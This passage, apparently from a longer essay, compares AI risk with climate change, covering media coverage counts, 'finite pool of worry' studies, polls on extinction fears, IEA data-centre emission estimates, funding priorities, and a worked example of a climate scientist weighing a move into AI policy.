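AI gets more news coverage than climate change. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10% of stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change. Only about 0.05% mentioned both, a quarter of what would be expected by chance, so journalists seem to treat them as separate subjects. However, Simon counted every mention of AI, including in stories about share prices and new gadgets, and most of the AI stories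 probably had nothing to do with extinction.

Climate coverage fell by 14% in 2025 across 131 outlets in 59 countries, according to CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). Max Boykoff, who leads the count, blames shrinking newsrooms, tired readers, the politicisation of climate science and the volume of news from the Trump administration. He doesn't mention AI. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* shows that coverage peaked in 2021, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of 2022, so the decline began before AI was a major story. Part of the decline may also come from a change in vocabulary. James Painter of the Reuters Institute told Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* that British articles about the "net zero" target sometimes don't contain the count's search terms.

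### Can people worry about two things at once?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that worrying about a new threat makes them worry less about an old one. Studies of the 2008 recession gave this idea some support, because concern about climate change fell as people lost money, though Covid was a much harder test of it.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth their rating fell very slightly. Asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half. Sisco, Constantino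 and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less.

War doesn't seem to displace climate worry either. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of the people who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. This doesn't show that war causes climate worry, because nobody had asked these people before the invasion, and anxious people may give high answers to both questions.

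Some evidence does suggest that other crises can reduce concern about climate change. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets during Covid surges, though the effect weakened in 2021 and 2022. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe a European experiment in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, so people's willingness to pay may change more easily than their worry.

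Covid closed schools and shops without displacing worry about the climate, so warnings about future AI probably won't displace it either. But Covid was an emergency, and AI may compete more directly with climate change to be seen as the great danger of the coming decades, though nobody has tested whether it does.

### What people say when asked about both

GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reported that 64% of people in 31 countries and territories thought climate change was a very serious global challenge, while 26% said the same of AI. Climate change also ranked above AI when Americans chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list in 2023. About 38% chose climate change and 17% chose AI, while 55% chose nuclear war. The gap between climate change and AI was wider in a British survey that offered no list, where 58% named climate change and 9% named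 AI. Many respondents therefore fear extinction from climate change more than researchers such as Halstead and Ord do.

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans which causes were "most likely to cause human extinction", again allowing up to three answers, and 34% chose climate change. That is four points lower than in the earlier poll, hardly more than the margin of error. If fear of extinction from AI were replacing fear of extinction from climate change, the share should have fallen sharply.

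Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 22 June 2026).

Climate concern has weakened in some rich countries. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) asked people in the G7 countries and in Brazil, India, China and South Africa to rate 32 risks. People in the G7 ranked cyberattacks, economic crises and disinformation highest, while people in the other four countries put climate change, extreme weather and inequality first. The share of people who see climate change as an imminent risk to their country has been declining, which Kekst CNC links to the political and economic crises that dominate the news. *New threat hierarchy*, an article about the index on the Polish business site Brandsit, reports that robots and AI rose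 twelve places in five years. Concern about AI has therefore grown as concern about the climate has fallen, but worries about cyberattacks and recessions are at least as likely as worries about AI to have caused that fall.

Campaigners may also underestimate the support they still have. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) found that in many high-income countries, people who think climate change is very serious greatly underestimate how many of their neighbours agree. In ten countries, the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

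### How much does AI add to warming?

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, use a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published estimates in *Energy and AI* in April 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emits each year.

| Data centres | Electricity used | Share of world electricity | Carbon dioxide from that electricity | Share of present world emissions |
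|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 1.5% | 180 million tonnes | 0.5% |
| 2030, central forecast | 945 TWh | just under 3% | 320 million tonnes | 0.8% |
| 2035, fastest growth | 1,700 TWh | 4.4% | 500 million tonnes | 1.3% |

These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments, although AI causes much of the growth. Ten years of emissions at the 2030 level would warm the world by a little over a thousandth of a degree. That warming is tiny, but at Bressler's estimate of deaths per tonne, which is probably too high for present policies, a single year of emissions at that level would kill about 72,000 people by 2100.

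The effect is much larger in some places. Data centres already use about a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and a cluster of new ones can keep a gas-fired power station open for years. In a 2025 poll reported in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. For these people, concerns about AI and the climate overlap.

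AI can also reduce emissions by forecasting wind power, running heating systems more efficiently or helping to find better battery materials. The IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, nearly three times what data centres would emit even with the fastest growth. Nicholas Stern and colleagues at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq estimated that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, food and cars alone. Boston Consulting Group suggested that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, but this estimate deserves the most suspicion because Google, which sells AI, commissioned the report.

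All three figures are for potential savings from AI, whereas its electricity use is already happening. The IEA warned that nothing yet ensures such wide adoption. People also tend to use more energy services when they become cheaper, and oil companies can use the same tools to find and pump more oil.

Many of these savings would come from modest programs that manage a building or a power grid, and the IEA's estimate assumes no new breakthroughs. A pause in training the most powerful models would therefore preserve much of the climate benefit, so people who want AI for the climate needn't oppose one. Some rules could serve both causes. If large data centres had to declare their electricity use, climate officials could plan for it, and AI inspectors would know where the biggest training runs might be taking place.

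### Could a hotter world make AI harder to control?

Drought and heat can raise the risk of war by ruining harvests and incomes. In their review of the research, Błaszczyk and Dyczek report that climate-related disasters make conflict more likely mainly in poor, populous countries that exclude some ethnic groups from power. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues asked eleven experts how much climate had contributed to civil wars and similar conflicts over the past century. The experts often disagreed with one another, and their best estimates ranged from 3 to 20% of the risk. They thought poverty, weak governments and a history of violence mattered more.

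An agreement to limit dangerous AI would need rival governments to admit inspectors and trust their findings. A border crisis or competition for grain would make that harder, and generals who expect a war are less willing to give up a new weapon. Cooperation is already weakening for other reasons. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks economic confrontation between states as the top immediate risk and describes growing pressure on international institutions.

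Climate change could make an AI treaty harder to reach, but the effect is probably weak over the next decade. Ten more years of emissions will add little warming, and the countries where heat is most likely to start a war aren't the ones that train frontier models. Making a treaty easier is therefore a poor reason to choose climate work for someone who expects transformative AI by 2035. It is a better reason for someone who expects it in 2070, because warming would by then have had decades to strain relations between the powers that must agree.

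### What a government should fund

Governments can afford to fund both AI safety and climate work. An extra $17 billion a year for AI safety would be about nine times what philanthropists expect to give in 2026, but less than 1% of current climate spending. The two would rarely compete for staff, since climate work needs engineers who can build power lines and AI safety needs people who can test language models. Many climate measures also make power cheaper and air cleaner, which offsets part of their cost.

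Richards and colleagues make a stronger argument about time. A parliament has a limited number of days for debate, and a president can press another leader on only a few subjects at a summit. If AI legislation and a climate bill need the same small committee in the same month, one of them will wait. A government can reduce the conflict by giving each subject its own regulator and permanent negotiators, which it can do without deciding which problem is worse.

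### Where a donor's next $1,000 should go

A donor can't fund everything, so the total size of each problem matters less than what their gift would change. On the earlier figures for philanthropy, with a 1% risk of extinction, average climate giving would have to be 34 times as tractable as average AI safety giving to do as much good. But a donor might do more good than the average AI safety gift by finding an unusually good climate campaign, such as one that needs a few thousand dollars more for lawyers to defend a clean-air law.

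The AI gift may also replace money that was coming anyway. Suppose there were a 97% chance that a large funder would have paid for the same project, and that the funder would leave the money it saved unspent. The expected value of the gift would then fall to 3% of the amount given, and the advantage would disappear. If the funder would instead spend its savings on another good safety project, little would be lost. Before giving, a donor should therefore ask the group what it would do with the money and which other funders have turned it down.

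A gift of $1,000 is too small to change how much good the next dollar does in either field, so someone who only wants to save the most lives should give it all to the field where it would save more. Splitting the gift makes sense for people with two separate aims. They might give to climate work because they have contributed to climate change, and to AI safety because the possible loss is so great.

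### What one person should work on

A donation is worth the same whoever gives it, but people differ greatly in what they can do. An excellent battery chemist may be a mediocre lobbyist, and an organisation that would welcome her donation might have no use for her labour. Motivation matters too, because useful careers take years to build. Someone who moves to AI out of duty, resents it and leaves after three years will have spent most of that time learning. A particular person can therefore do more good by working on one problem even if she is certain that the other is worse for the world.

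Suppose a 35-year-old climate scientist who studies heatwaves and advises a national weather service is thinking of moving into AI policy, and would contribute nothing in her first two years while she learned the field. The table shows how many times more valuable a year of an established AI policy specialist's work must be than a year of her current work for the move to break even. This multiple depends on how good she becomes and how many years remain before the important decisions about AI have been made. The table compares only the work she would do before then.

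| Years left | She becomes a tenth as good as the specialist | Half as good | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 times | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 13 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 11 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |

Her ability at AI policy matters far more than the AI timeline. Lengthening the timeline from five years to twenty lowers the threshold by about a third, while raising her ability from a tenth as good to equally good lowers it by 90%. She may be wasting her time if she reads forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive but doesn't find out whether she is good at AI policy.

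These facts would decide it:

- *Who would replace her.* If a strong applicant is waiting for her post, the climate loses little when she goes. If she alone keeps a heat-warning system running, people may die for lack of it.
- *How soon her present work pays off.* Her heat warnings are a stronger reason to stay than any projection for 2090.
- *What the new job is.* An offer to help draft inspection rules is worth much more than a vague plan to enter the field.
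- *Which of her skills carry over.* She has explained uncertain forecasts to ministers and may have worked on IPCC reports. Anyone who tried to build a similar body for AI would need that experience, but it would be less use in a technical team.
- *How likely she thinks a catastrophe is.* At 10% the case for moving is strong if she has a good offer. At 0.1% she would need to be unusually well suited to the new work.
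- *Whether she could bear it.* Some people find that working on a danger calms them, and others lie awake. She should also ask whether she would miss the science.
- *What the move would cost at home.* A fixed-term contract in another city is harder to accept with a mortgage, or if she hopes to have a child soon.

She may not have to leave her field completely. Regulators who deal with data centres need people who understand both power grids and emissions, and a year's secondment to one of their offices would let her try the work while her university kept her post open. By the end, she and her new colleagues should know whether she is closer to a tenth as good as a specialist or half as good, though they will probably still disagree about whether they have five years or twenty.
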